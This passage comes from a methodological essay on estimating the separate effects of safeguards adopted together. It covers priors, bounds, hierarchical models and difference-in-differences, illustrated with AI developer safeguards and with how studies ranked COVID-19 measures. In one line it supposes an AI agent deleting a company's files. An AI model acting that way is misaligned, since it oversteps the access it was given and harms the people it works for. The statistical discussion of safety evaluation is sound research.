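Combining several sources can also narrow a range. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians bound the survival rate under a treatment at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, which means between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range, though the narrowest, does not affect this result. Researchers could combine bounds from several AI developers in the same way, but they would have to assume that a safeguard works equally well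 for each developer's users.

### Where a defensible prior could come from

A narrow prior is reasonable if good evidence supports it. Suppose the developer had earlier switched the identity check on for a random half of its accounts, and the check had prevented 25% of incidents, with a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale. The prior for the check would be as narrow as the second analyst's but centred on a 25% reduction. The filter's rate ratio would then be 0.81, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.06, and most of the combined reduction would be attributed to the check.

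However, the test may have used last year's model and attackers. The FDA faces a similar problem when companies use results from adults to support a drug for children. At full weight, the adult results would often overwhelm those of the children's trial, so the FDA recommends centring the prior on the adult estimate but widening its spread. If the analyst doubles the standard deviation of the check's prior to 0.2, the filter's interval widens to between 0.56 and 1.24. The FDA also describes mixing an informative prior with a vague one, so that the old evidence counts for less if the new data contradict it. This helps only if the new data can reveal the contradiction, and here they can contradict beliefs about the total effect but not beliefs about how that total is split between the measures.

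Knowing how a safeguard works can also limit the plausible estimates of its effect, as the case files did in the fourth row. Experience in other industries is weaker evidence. Banks have long checked identities, but a fraudster who wants money may respond to those checks differently from someone who wants a dangerous answer from a chatbot. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes starting from the rate of harm in the relevant field and updating it as incidents accumulate. That could work for estimating the overall rate of harm, but when measures always appear together, more incidents will not correct a mistaken split of the effect between them.

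Researchers can also ask experts for probabilities, using a structured procedure that lets each expert revise their answers after seeing the others' reasoning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. This is again a bundle effect. To divide it between the two measures, researchers would also need the experts' estimates of the risk with each measure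 alone.

Expert estimates can be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

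After learning the result, the participants predicted what a repeat in 2026 would find for novices with language models. Half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. An analyst who used that narrow range as the width of a prior would be relying heavily on a group that had just missed by a factor of five. The size of past errors in similar forecasts is a better guide to the width.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests a cheaper procedure, in which language models act as a panel of experts who exchange reasons and revise their estimates. In cybersecurity, the panels' estimates correlated with results on capability benchmarks at 0.87 to 0.95. Nobody can observe most of the risks that such panels would estimate, so the paper has to rely on indirect checks like this one. Predicting benchmark results is also a different skill from estimating how much each of two safeguards contributed.

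### Sharing information across developers

A *hierarchical prior* treats a measure's effects at different developers as draws from one common distribution, whose average and spread the analyst also estimates. This moves each developer's estimate towards the average, and the weaker the developer's own data, the more it moves. Suppose one developer's data suggest that its filter prevents 45% of incidents (a log change of −0.60), with a standard error of 0.30. The average across developers is a reduction of 18% (−0.20), and effects vary between developers with a standard deviation of 0.20. The developer's own data get a weight of 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.30²), or 31%, and the combined estimate is a reduction of 28%.

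This method assumes that the developers are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect at one than at another. In an example from the FDA, this assumption fails because a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule should work better in patients whose tumours have it. Similarly, a strict identity check should stop more people than a lax one. An analyst can include these known differences in the model and assume exchangeability only for the remaining differences.

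Hierarchical priors do not solve the problem of joint adoption. If 21 developers all install both measures, pooling their data gives a very precise estimate of the average sum of the two effects but no information about how that sum divides between them. A developer that installs only the filter does provide some information about the split, but it applies to other developers only to the extent that their filters work similarly. Suppose that developer's filter has a rate ratio of exactly 0.70, effects vary across developers with a standard deviation of 0.20 on the log scale, and the analyst knows nothing else about the average effect. The 95% interval for the filter at another developer would still run from 0.40 to 1.22, before taking that developer's own data into account. With so few developers, the analyst would also be partly guessing at the 0.20.

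### Checking how much the prior matters

Analysts can publish the prior beside the posterior. In the second analysis, the check's interval was 0.82 to 1.22 before the data and 0.81 to 1.19 afterwards, which shows readers that the data hardly affected it. But the filter's interval went from 0.38 to 2.66 before the data to 0.48 to 0.81 afterwards, and a reader who saw only those figures would conclude that the data were very informative about the filter. Readers also need to see the check's prior, and how the results change without it, to notice that the filter's result depends on that prior.

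For each measure in turn, analysts should therefore repeat the calculation with a sceptical prior, which gives a large effect a low probability, and with a favourable one. If the ranking of the measures reverses, as it does between the second and third rows of the table, the data do not support a ranking. The FDA asks drug companies to plan such reruns and report the results.

The posterior correlation between the two effects is −0.96 with equal priors, because raising the estimate of one effect means lowering the other by nearly as much. In the second analysis it is only −0.69, because the narrow prior already holds the check's effect close to zero. A moderate correlation is therefore not enough to show that the data separated the measures.

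Comparing the prior's predictions with what happened also helps. If an analyst had given each measure a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the observed fall would have been almost three standard deviations from the expected change of zero. That would be a clear sign that at least one of the priors was too sceptical, though it would not show which one.

Some priors that look neutral still predict a change in incidents on average. The normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 makes a rise and a fall in incidents equally likely, but it implies that a measure will raise incidents by 13% on average, because doubling the rate adds more incidents than halving it removes. Analysts should convert their priors into expected numbers of incidents before using them.

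Finally, analysts should fix their priors before they see the data. A company that knows incidents fell by 40% can credit whichever safeguard it prefers by choosing the standard deviation of one prior. The FDA asks companies to justify their priors in the trial's protocol and to disclose any contrary evidence and any sources they left out. AI developers could file similar justifications with a regulator before they release a model with new safeguards.

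### Acting before anyone knows the split

The main argument for using priors despite these problems is that decisions cannot wait. A developer that must decide this month whether to keep the identity check will act on some belief about it, whether or not anyone writes that belief down. Writing it down lets critics change it and see how the answer changes. Priors also use real knowledge. For example, few people would believe that the filter adds 10 incidents while the check prevents 26, although the data are consistent with it.

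Medicine has a precedent for formally using prior evidence. Rebyota, a treatment that prevents recurrent gut infections, won American approval in 2022 after a trial whose main analysis included the results of an earlier one. The later trial assigned patients to the treatment or a placebo at random, so its own data could identify the effect, and the earlier results only made the estimate more precise. When two safeguards always appear together, the prior has to determine how much of their combined effect is due to each.

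The main objection is that a prior can make an assumption look like a finding. Suppose a company's safety report stated that its filter prevents 38% of incidents, with a 95% interval from 19% to 52%. Few readers would guess that this precision came from the second analyst's prior belief that identity checks do little. Manski calls such unwarranted precision "incredible certitude" and blames it partly on incentives, since the scientific community and the public reward strong conclusions. A company that wants to drop a costly identity check has a reason to prefer a sceptical prior for it.

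This objection is a convincing argument against publishing only the posterior, but a less convincing one against using priors at all. A report can give the bounds first and then show where different priors place the effect within them. If people agree that neither measure does harm, they could still accept that the filter caused somewhere between none and all of the fall, even if they disagree about identity checks.

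Decision-makers can also act on the bounds alone. Removing the check would add between 0 and 16 incidents per 100,000 sessions. Suppose running the check is as bad for the developer as 10 incidents. A developer with a credible prior would keep the check if it expected the check to prevent more than 10. Without such a prior, it could choose the option with the better worst case. Keeping the check is as bad as 34 incidents (the 24 that occur with it in place, plus 10 for running it), while removing it could lead to 40, so this rule favours keeping it.

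Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice. Keeping a useless check would waste 10, while removing a fully effective one would lose 6 (16 minus 10), so this rule favours removal. Both rules are reasonable, and the choice depends on how the developer wants to treat worst cases.

Manski shows that minimax regret favours a mixture when the decision-maker can treat people differently. Here the developer would keep the check for 37.5% of accounts, which limits regret to 3.75 whichever extreme is true. If it chose those accounts at random, it would also begin to learn the check's separate effect, as long as attackers did not move to the accounts without the check.

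## Observation: models that ranked COVID-19 measures

Research groups ranked COVID-19 measures by comparing countries. Their models resemble the regression for the filter and the identity check, but they also put priors on the effects and describe how an epidemic grows. The groups published their code, so critics could rerun the models and see how much of each ranking came from the data.

### How the models work

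A measure reduces contact between people, which lowers the reproduction number, R. R determines how fast infections grow or shrink. Some of those infections show up days or weeks later in the official counts of cases and deaths. The models estimate the measures' effects by finding values that make the predicted counts match the reported ones.

The equation for the first step gives R in country *c* on day *t*:

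*R*(*c*, *t*) = *R*₀(*c*) × exp(−*α*₁*x*₁) × exp(−*α*₂*x*₂) × …

Here *R*₀ is the country's value before any measures, *x*₁ is 1 while the first measure is in force and 0 otherwise, and *α*₁ is that measure's effect. An effect of 0.48 multiplies R by 0.62, a reduction of 38%. Each further measure cuts R by a percentage of its already reduced value. For example, if R starts at 3.3, a measure that cuts it by 38% brings it to 2.05, a second that cuts it by 18% brings it to 1.68, and a third that cuts it by 42% brings it to 0.97, which is below 1, so the epidemic shrinks.

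Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, list the assumptions behind this equation. The equation assumes that each measure has the same percentage effect in every country and on every day, regardless of which other measures are in force. It also assumes that only the recorded measures change R, and that each takes full effect on its first day. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are false and ask how much the results depend on them.

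### How lockdown came to get 81%

The best-known estimate comes from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), a team based mainly at Imperial College London. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* used daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020, along with the dates on which each country closed schools, banned public events, encouraged social distancing, told people who were ill to isolate and ordered a lockdown. R fell by 82% on average, from about 3.8 to 0.66. The model attributed an 81% reduction to lockdown, with a 95% interval from 75% to 87%, and almost none to the other four measures. Flaxman and colleagues wrote that the effect of lockdown was identifiable, but that the separate effects of the other four were not, because governments had introduced them so close together.

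The paper also estimated that the measures had together prevented 3.1 million deaths, compared with a scenario in which R stayed at its starting value and nobody became more careful on their own. Readers had opened the paper 250,000 times by June 2020, according to *The coronavirus response*, which also cites a report that the Belgian state used the paper in a legal case to defend its policy.

The death counts contained little information about the order of events. In the model, a death follows the infection by 24 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 days. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that most of the measures began within one week. People infected before and after a given measure therefore died during the same weeks, so the estimated effect of each measure depended heavily on the prior.

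The model had six shared effects, one for each measure and one for the start of whichever measure came first. The team gave each a gamma distribution, shifted slightly so that all six together could raise R by at most 5%. This makes every total reduction equally likely in advance, but not every way of splitting it among the six effects. Leaving aside the small shift, the prior gives an 82% probability that a single effect makes up more than half of the total on the log scale, compared with 19% if every split were equally likely. Data that determine only the total cannot change the 82% probability, for the same reason that they could not divide the credit between the filter and the check.

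Gustafsson and colleagues compared two ways that six measures could produce the reduction the data required. The prior density was about 28,000 times as high when one measure produced nearly all of the reduction as when all six had equal effects. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* also criticises the prior for favouring a few large changes in R over several smaller ones. Its analysis of British deaths appears to contradict the Imperial finding that infections kept rising until the eve of lockdown.

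Scott, Gandy and colleagues (2021) explain the Imperial researchers' choice of prior in *epidemia*, a paper on the team's modelling software. The measures were unlikely to increase transmission much, and a symmetric prior would have allowed large positive and negative effects to cancel each other out. That is a good argument for ruling out large increases but not for expecting one measure to dominate, and a different prior could have ruled out large increases without that expectation.

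### The Swedish exception

Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries that did not order a lockdown, yet its deaths also fell. This would be hard to explain if each measure had the same effect in every country and lockdown accounted for nearly all of the measures' combined effect. However, the published model had an extra term that gave the last measure in each country an additional effect specific to that country.

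When critics reran the code, the ban on public events, which was Sweden's last measure, reduced R by 71% there and by less than 2% in the other ten countries. Taken literally, this means that banning events worked almost as well as a lockdown in the one country that didn't lock down, and had almost no effect in the ten that did. The model fitted the Swedish deaths badly without the extra term that allowed this difference. Had the term been left out, readers could have seen the poor fit in the published graphs.

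The critics then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last. Sweden had banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and the Imperial team had used both dates in different versions. It was also debatable whether Sweden had closed its schools, since older students studied online while younger children still attended. Gustafsson and colleagues report that, for the same epidemic, these definitions determined whether the events ban, the school closure or the social distancing advice got the credit.

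This is strong evidence against the model's ranking, because a real effect should not move from one policy to another when a researcher edits a date. It does not show that lockdowns failed. In the ten countries that locked down, the death data are compatible with a large effect of lockdown, but also with smaller effects from several measures, which the model attributed to the last one. Flaxman and colleagues had found that lockdown's effect remained large even when it could differ freely between countries. But a country-specific term that starts on the day of lockdown can also absorb anything else that changed in that country at about that time.

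Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) answered the critique in *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. According to Scott and colleagues, the reply used a version of the model in which the effect of every measure could vary between countries. This treats the measures more equally than giving extra freedom only to the last one, but it cannot add the missing variation in dates. Germany banned public events and imposed its lockdown at the same time, and letting both effects vary gives the model more ways to explain the same German deaths.

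### A second Imperial model

The Imperial team had also built a model for American states in which R depends on how much people move around instead of on government measures. Other researchers applied it to the European data, using Google's figures on visits to shops, workplaces and stations. In this model, lockdown seemed to add little in most of the countries. British R, for example, had already fallen from 4.46 to 1.46 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.20) by the time the lockdown began. The two models produced similar-looking curves of daily deaths, but the mobility model scored better on two standard criteria for comparing Bayesian models.

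The Imperial team responded with a third model that included both mobility and lockdown, and lockdown still reduced R in that model. When the critics added the other measures to the model, banning public events and ordering a lockdown had effects of similar size.

Two models from the same team fitted the same deaths but produced very different estimates of lockdown's effect. That undermines the 81% figure, but the mobility model is also a poor guide to lockdown's effect. A lockdown works largely by keeping people at home, so a model that includes mobility may count part of the lockdown's effect as an effect of mobility. The critics doubted the value of putting lockdown and mobility in one model, and they did not claim that lockdown had no effect. *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, points out that people can oppose lockdowns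 because of their downsides without claiming that they do nothing. Its writer, like Flaxman, is sceptical of the claim that lockdowns do nothing.

### Forty-one countries

Data from more countries gave a better chance of separating the measures' effects. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 34 European and 7 other countries for January to May 2020. Two researchers independently entered the dates of each country's measures, because existing public databases had gaps and errors. The model used cases as well as deaths and let the effect of every measure vary between countries. Its prior for each measure gave an 80% probability that the measure reduced R.

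The intervals around the estimates in the table are wider than ordinary credible intervals because they also include how much an effect might differ from country to country. The last column shows how often an estimate stayed in the same size category when the researchers changed the model or the data in 206 ways. The categories were small (a reduction below 17.5%), moderate (up to 35%) and large (above 35%).

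| Measure | Reduction in R (95% prediction interval) | Most common size across 206 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% (0 to 40) | Moderate in 81% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 | 34% (12 to 52) | Moderate in 66% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 | 42% (17 to 60) | Large in 99% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% (−8 to 40) | Moderate in 58% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% (−3 to 49) | Moderate in 98% |
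| Schools and universities closed | 38% (16 to 54) | Large in 96% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to all the others | 13% (−5 to 31) | Small in 96% |

The figures for gatherings and businesses are cumulative. Closing most nonessential businesses cut R by 27% in total, but only by about 11% if the high-risk ones had already closed.

The estimated effect of a stay-at-home order is much smaller here than the Imperial study's estimate for lockdown, but the two estimates measure different things. Countries that ordered people to stay at home nearly always had the other measures in force already, so Brauner and colleagues estimated only what the order added. They thought the Imperial figure for lockdown included the effects of several other measures. Together, all the measures in their study reduced R by 77%, close to the Imperial team's 82%. The two groups nearly agreed on the bundle effect but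 divided it differently among the measures, as one would expect when governments adopt measures together.

For an average pair of measures, the larger dataset contained 504 country-days (one country on one day) with one measure but not the other. The lowest figure was 148, for the 1,000-person and 100-person limits on gatherings. The estimates for different measures were also only weakly correlated, which suggests that collinearity was manageable.

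That is real progress over 11 countries, but the 504 country-days are not independent cases. They average about 12 days for each of the 41 countries, and consecutive days in a country such as Denmark share the same hospitals, habits and reporting rules. The number of countries that adopted the two measures at clearly different times would better indicate how strong the evidence is.

Brauner and colleagues could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because only Iceland and Sweden closed universities without closing schools. They instead reported a joint effect of 38%. A government that wanted to reopen schools and keep universities closed would have learned little from that estimate.

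### Testing the models on hidden measures and new countries

A ranking could also depend on the form of the equation, so Sharma and colleagues compared eight model structures, including the Imperial one. In one alternative, the effects of measures add instead of multiplying. For example, if educational institutions account for 25% of the original transmission and businesses for 35%, closing both removes 60% of it. Other versions let effects differ between countries or used only data on deaths. Six of the eight included "transmission noise", random changes in transmission that no recorded measure explains.

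Nobody knew the true effects, so the researchers tested the models indirectly. They fitted each model without six of the countries and then checked how well it predicted cases and deaths there. In a second test, they removed a known measure from the data. If they removed school closures, for instance, a good model should treat the missing effect as unexplained noise, not attribute it to a ban on gatherings that began the same week. They repeated this for each measure and calculated how much the estimates for the others changed. They also did the reverse, adding measures from another database.

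Models that included noise in transmission predicted better, and their effect estimates changed less when a measure was left out of the data. The researchers then dropped the two models without noise, including the Imperial model, and tested the remaining six under changes to the data and to the assumed delays. The ranking of measures was fairly stable, with closing schools and universities together among the most effective and stay-at-home orders among the least.

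This is somewhat circular, because stability was one of the reasons for keeping the six. A model can also be stable because of how it is built. The additive model's effect estimates changed least when measures were hidden, but they are shares of a fixed total, which limits how much they can change.

Testing a model by its predictions has a different weakness, which is that a model can forecast deaths well in a country that adopts the usual combination of measures and still misjudge how much each measure contributed. The earlier table of accounts that fit a fall from 40 to 24 incidents has the same problem. "Only the filter works" and "only the check works" lead to the same prediction for a new developer that adopts both measures, and that prediction is right whichever account is true. Testing the estimated contribution of each measure requires predictions for a country with an unusual combination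 of measures.

### What the estimates mean if effects vary

Sharma and colleagues also asked what a model estimates when effects do depend on context. They worked out the answer for a simplified model in which R is known exactly, taking the effects of the other measures as given. The estimated multiplier for a measure is

exp(−*α*) = (average actual R while the measure was in force) / (average R predicted for those days without it).

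Both averages are geometric means over every day and country with the measure. The estimate is therefore an average additional effect in the situations where governments used the measure. Mask mandates, for example, appeared in the data only alongside several other measures, so the data give no information about mandates on their own.

For example, the identity check reduces incidents by 25% without the filter (from 40 to 30) and by 14% with it (from 28 to 24). The formula gives a reduction of 15% if nine in ten observations of the check come from developers that also have the filter, and 24% if only one in ten do. The check works the same way in both datasets, so two careful studies could produce different estimates only because developers had combined the measures differently.

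### The second wave

European governments brought back many restrictions in autumn 2020, often region by region. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) collected data on 17 measures in 114 regions of seven countries for *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*. The data took about 950 hours to collect manually. Flaxman, Mishra and Samir Bhatt, who worked on the original Imperial study, were co-authors.

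The timing of measures in the second wave made their effects much easier to separate. On average, 83% of a country's other measures had started in the same ten-day period as any given measure in the first wave, compared with 23% in the second. For pairs of measures that the researchers could separate, the data contained an average of 6,969 region-days with one measure but not the other. The model also allowed R to drift over time for reasons unrelated to the recorded measures. The estimates kept broadly the same order under 86 changes to the model and data, though the separate estimates for schools and universities were still not robust.

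All the measures together reduced R by 66% in the second wave, less than in the first. The effect of closing educational institutions changed most. Closing schools and universities reduced R by 38% in the first wave, but closing all educational institutions reduced it by 7% (interval 4% to 10%) in the second. Sharma and colleagues suggest that schools had become safer, since many now tested pupils, improved ventilation and kept groups apart. The first closures may also have alarmed the public more than later ones would.

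The two estimates could both be right, because schools had taken few precautions when governments closed them in the spring and many by the time of the autumn closures. The first-wave effect was large in 96% of the 206 conditions, but a minister who took this as a sign that it would last would have badly overestimated what another closure could achieve. The conditions varied how researchers analysed the spring of 2020, so they could not show what would happen after schools changed.

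The researchers tested both sets of estimates on a third wave, in six countries between January and May 2021. When governments imposed or lifted measures, first-wave estimates overpredicted the change in R by 18 percentage points on average, and second-wave estimates by 2. This is a harder test than predicting a country left out of the same wave, because both behaviour and the virus had changed. A new variant that arrived on the same day as a measure could still distort the comparison.

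### Estimating sets of measures

Some researchers have stopped trying to isolate single measures. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, argue that no measure has one constant effect, because measures interact and conditions change. They divided the period from March 2020 to November 2021 into 28 parts, each with a different set of measures, and estimated

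effectiveness = 1 − (observed R) / (R expected without measures).

They calculated the expected R from the season, the variants in circulation and the share of people who were immune, which they estimated from blood surveys and vaccination records. If the expected R is 2.2 and the observed R is 1.1, the set of measures is 50% effective. They found roughly that effectiveness in both of the strictest periods, early 2020 and early 2021.

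The method avoids dividing credit among measures, but its result depends on the counterfactual. The estimated effectiveness fell below zero in July 2021, and Backer and colleagues suggest this was because people had more contacts after nightclubs reopened than in the reference period of early 2020. The estimate therefore includes every change in behaviour since that period, whether or not a measure caused it.

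Their 50% is also well below the figures of around 80% for the first wave. They attribute the difference to the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. They used an average of 4 days, where other studies used 5 to 7. Suppose infections grow by 20% a day before the measures and shrink by 5% a day afterwards. If every infected person infects others after exactly 4 days, R falls from 1.2⁴ = 2.07 to 0.95⁴ = 0.81, a reduction of 61%. With an interval of 6.5 days, the same growth rates give a fall from 3.27 to 0.72, or 78%. So even the estimated effect of the whole bundle can depend heavily on a number that the researchers take from other sources.

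### Whether agreement between models is evidence

When many models give the same ranking, it is reasonable to conclude that the ranking is correct if the models would go wrong in different ways. For example, additive and multiplicative equations lead to different errors about interactions, so if both give the same ranking, such an error is less likely to have produced it.

But the models may all be wrong in the same way. For example, identity checks might do nothing, while every developer that introduces them also limits how many actions its AI agents may take, which prevents 30% of incidents. If no database records the limit, every model would attribute the 30% reduction to the checks, whether it assumes that effects add or multiply. Leaving out one developer would not change the result, and the models would still predict incidents correctly at new developers, because those introduce the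 limit too. Hiding the filter from the models would not reveal the error either, if developers adopt filters at times unrelated to when they introduce the checks.

A model with transmission noise can account for an unrecorded influence that comes and goes independently of the measures. Sharma and colleagues recognise that if such an influence arrives at the same time as a measure, the model may attribute its effect to that measure. They therefore warn against treating their estimates as causal and advise policymakers to use other kinds of evidence as well.

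The number of conditions can also make the testing look broader than it was. Of the 206 conditions in Brauner and colleagues' study, 125 varied the assumed generation interval and reporting delays, and 42 left out countries or regions. Only 14 tested sensitivity to unrecorded influences, by hiding known measures or adding others. A finding that an effect was "large in 96% of conditions" therefore mostly shows that it held up when the timing assumptions changed. Giving each kind of test equal weight and reporting the worst result within each would be more informative.

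Comparing the results of different methods can reveal errors that varying the equation within one method does not. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three methods on American data. Methods that did not explicitly compare places with and without a measure tended to give larger effects, because people had also changed their behaviour voluntarily at about the same time. Variations of a single method without such a comparison could all have shared that bias.

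Robustness tests are still worth running because failing one is informative. The Swedish result showed that the Imperial ranking depended on a definition, which was enough to reject that part of the ranking. Passing a test shows only that the errors it tested for did not produce the result.

Hiding a known measure from a model can also help estimate how much an unknown influence could distort the results. If hiding the strongest known measure moves the other estimates by 5 percentage points, an unknown influence of similar strength and timing might move them by about as much. A difference of 3 points between two measures would then be too small to support a ranking. A stronger influence, or one that coincided more closely with a single measure, could distort the estimates more.

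### Tests for a study of AI measures

A researcher ranking AI safety measures can apply the same tests, and can run one of them before collecting any incidents. The dates of the laws and of many company safeguards are public, so the researcher can choose an effect for each measure, use the real dates to generate artificial incident counts, and check whether the model recovers the chosen effects. Sharma and colleagues included simulation experiments among the checks on their second-wave model. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU Code and fall under the same laws from the same dates, so if the artificial data come only from these two companies, the model will not be able to separate those measures, and real incidents from the two companies would not help.

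The table lists further tests and the results that should stop a researcher from publishing a ranking.

| Test | How to apply it to AI | Result that rules out a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Change the definitions | Date SB 53 from its signing in September 2025, then from January 2026; count a filter as present only at its strict setting | Credit moves from one measure to another |
| Remove special terms | Fit the model without any extra effect for one developer or for the latest measure | The order changes, or one developer no longer fits |
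| Examine the prior's split | Calculate the probability, before the data, that one measure dominates | The data hardly change it |
| Count the separating cases | Name each developer that had one measure without the other | One or two developers determine the split |
| Hide a known measure | Delete the filter from the data and refit the model | The check's estimate moves by more than its lead over other measures |
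| Hold out developers | Predict incidents at a developer with an unusual combination of measures | A forecast that ignores the measures does as well |
| Vary outside numbers | Change the assumed reporting rate and the usage denominator within plausible limits | The order changes |

The extra term for the last measure is especially suspect in AI. During an epidemic, nobody knows whether the latest measure will be the last, so policymakers cannot use a model with such a term to make their next decision. AI developers keep adding safeguards, so if a model treated the newest one differently, its estimates of the safeguards' effects would have to be revised every few months.

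Holding out developers will be difficult because there are so few. Meta and xAI, which did not sign the full EU Code, have the unusual combinations of measures needed to test how a model divides the effect among measures. Leaving them out also removes much of the information that could separate the Code's effect from those of the other measures. A researcher could fit the model with and without them and report both results, but a ranking that can be tested on only two companies will remain weak.

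A study should also state which safeguards were already in place when each measure was introduced. For example, the finding "the identity check prevents 15% of incidents" should include "at developers that mostly had a filter". As with school closures, the figure may not last. Once a developer trains a model to refuse more of the dangerous requests itself, a filter has fewer left to block, and last year's estimate of the filter's effect will be too high. If attackers find new ways around the model's refusals, the filter may matter more. Researchers can test whether estimates last by using those from one generation of models to predict what happens when developers add or remove the same safeguard in the next.

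## Observation: what confounded the COVID-19 estimates

If transmission falls when a government introduces a measure, the models that ranked COVID-19 measures attribute the fall to that measure unless another term in the equation accounts for it. In the spring of 2020, people also became more careful on their own, governments timed their measures in response to the outbreak, and health agencies tested more people. Each of these can make a measure look more or less effective than it was.

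### People stayed at home before they had to

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) estimated how much of the collapse in American shopping legal orders caused. It used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by 60% between early March and mid-April 2020, and much of that fall came before most stay-at-home orders took effect.

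A simple regression that compares visits to a business with and without a county order suggests that orders cut visits by more than half. But a local outbreak both frightens customers and prompts officials to act, so the regression attributes the effect of fear to the orders. To separate the two, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while the neighbouring Iowa towns of Davenport and Bettendorf did not. Visits fell steeply on both sides of such borders, and legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall.

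The estimate was almost the same whether the neighbouring area issued an order later or not at all. Visits fell by 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by 5% when they repealed them. Customers did not start travelling further, which they would have done if many had crossed a border to shop. Busy stores lost more customers than quiet ones in the same industry, which fits a fear of infection better than a legal ban.

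*Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* (Callaway and Li, 2021) reports state figures that support the same conclusion. On 4 April 2020, trips to shops and leisure venues were 46% below normal in the ten states that issued no order that spring, and 53% below normal in the eight that acted earliest. The gap had doubled to 14 points by 25 April, so the orders may have mattered more as voluntary caution faded.

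The 7 points measure shopping, not infections. Comparing neighbours removes any effect that an order had on both sides of the border. If the Illinois order alarmed people in Iowa and kept some of them at home too, the comparison cannot detect it. Syverson does not conclude that lockdowns are useless. In Chicago Booth's *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse*, which also covers the lockdown study, he notes that people weigh their own risk of falling ill but not the full harm of infecting others, which is a reason to restrict contact beyond what people choose for themselves.

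AI users can also protect themselves. If the news reports that an agent deleted a company's files, other customers may withdraw their agents' permissions in the same week that the developer installs a monitor.

Voluntary caution can change the ranking of measures as well as the size of their effects. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to data from the same 500 American counties from March to August 2020. One was the model of Brauner and colleagues, which has no control group. The other two were versions of difference-in-differences, which remove any change that all counties share on a given day.

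| Measure | Model without a control group | Standard difference-in-differences | Version that allows effects to change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| School closure | R falls by 67% | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Stay-at-home order | No significant effect | R falls by 7% | R falls by 17% |

The changes shared by all counties were large. The measures alone explained 22% of the variation in how much time people spent at home. Adding a term for each day, with the same value in every county, raised that to 66%.

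Voluntary caution could therefore explain the gap between the estimates for school closures, but so could the timing of the closures. A term for each day also absorbs the real effect of any measure that every county adopts on that day. If most schools closed within the same few days, few counties with open schools remained for comparison, and the method could miss even a large effect.

### Governments acted because cases were rising

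Governments tended to impose strict measures where the outbreak was worst. On 21 March 2020, the eight American states that ordered people to stay at home earliest had an average of 115 recorded cases per million people, according to Callaway and Li, while the ten states without an order averaged 52. Four weeks later, the averages were about 3,700 and 1,300. Comparing only the later figures could make the orders appear to have increased the spread of the virus.

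The error can also make a measure look more helpful than it was, as *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies* (Goodman-Bacon and Marcus, 2020) explains with the example of Madrid and Liverpool. Spain imposed its lockdown on 14 March, ten days before the United Kingdom. Madrid's outbreak had grown faster and peaked earlier than Liverpool's, so infections in Madrid might have started to fall first even without a lockdown. Whether a measure looks harmful or helpful therefore depends partly on when in the epidemic governments tend to act.

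AI developers also respond to the outcome that an analyst wants to explain. A company that installs a monitor after its worst month will probably have fewer incidents the next month even if the monitor does nothing, because such a month is usually partly due to bad luck.

### Testing and reporting changed at the same time

Suppose infections fall from 10,000 to 8,000 a week after a lockdown. In the same weeks, the health agency expands its testing and detects 15% of infections instead of 10%. Recorded cases rise from 1,000 to 1,200, so the lockdown appears to have failed.

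A low detection rate biases the estimate less if it stays constant. If a health agency detects 10% of infections throughout and infections fall by 20%, recorded cases also fall by 20%. Comparing places also helps if testing expands equally in all of them. The estimate is biased when testing improves more in the places that adopt the measure, which might happen if a severe outbreak prompts a government to adopt the measure and expand testing together.

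Some researchers used deaths instead of cases for this reason, though deaths follow infections by weeks. The delay between infection and diagnosis also helps check whether a measure caused a drop in cases. Symptoms take about five days to appear, so a lockdown is unlikely to have caused a drop in recorded cases the day after it began.

The same problem would arise if an AI law required companies to adopt a safeguard and to report their incidents from the same date.

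### How contagion misleads difference-in-differences

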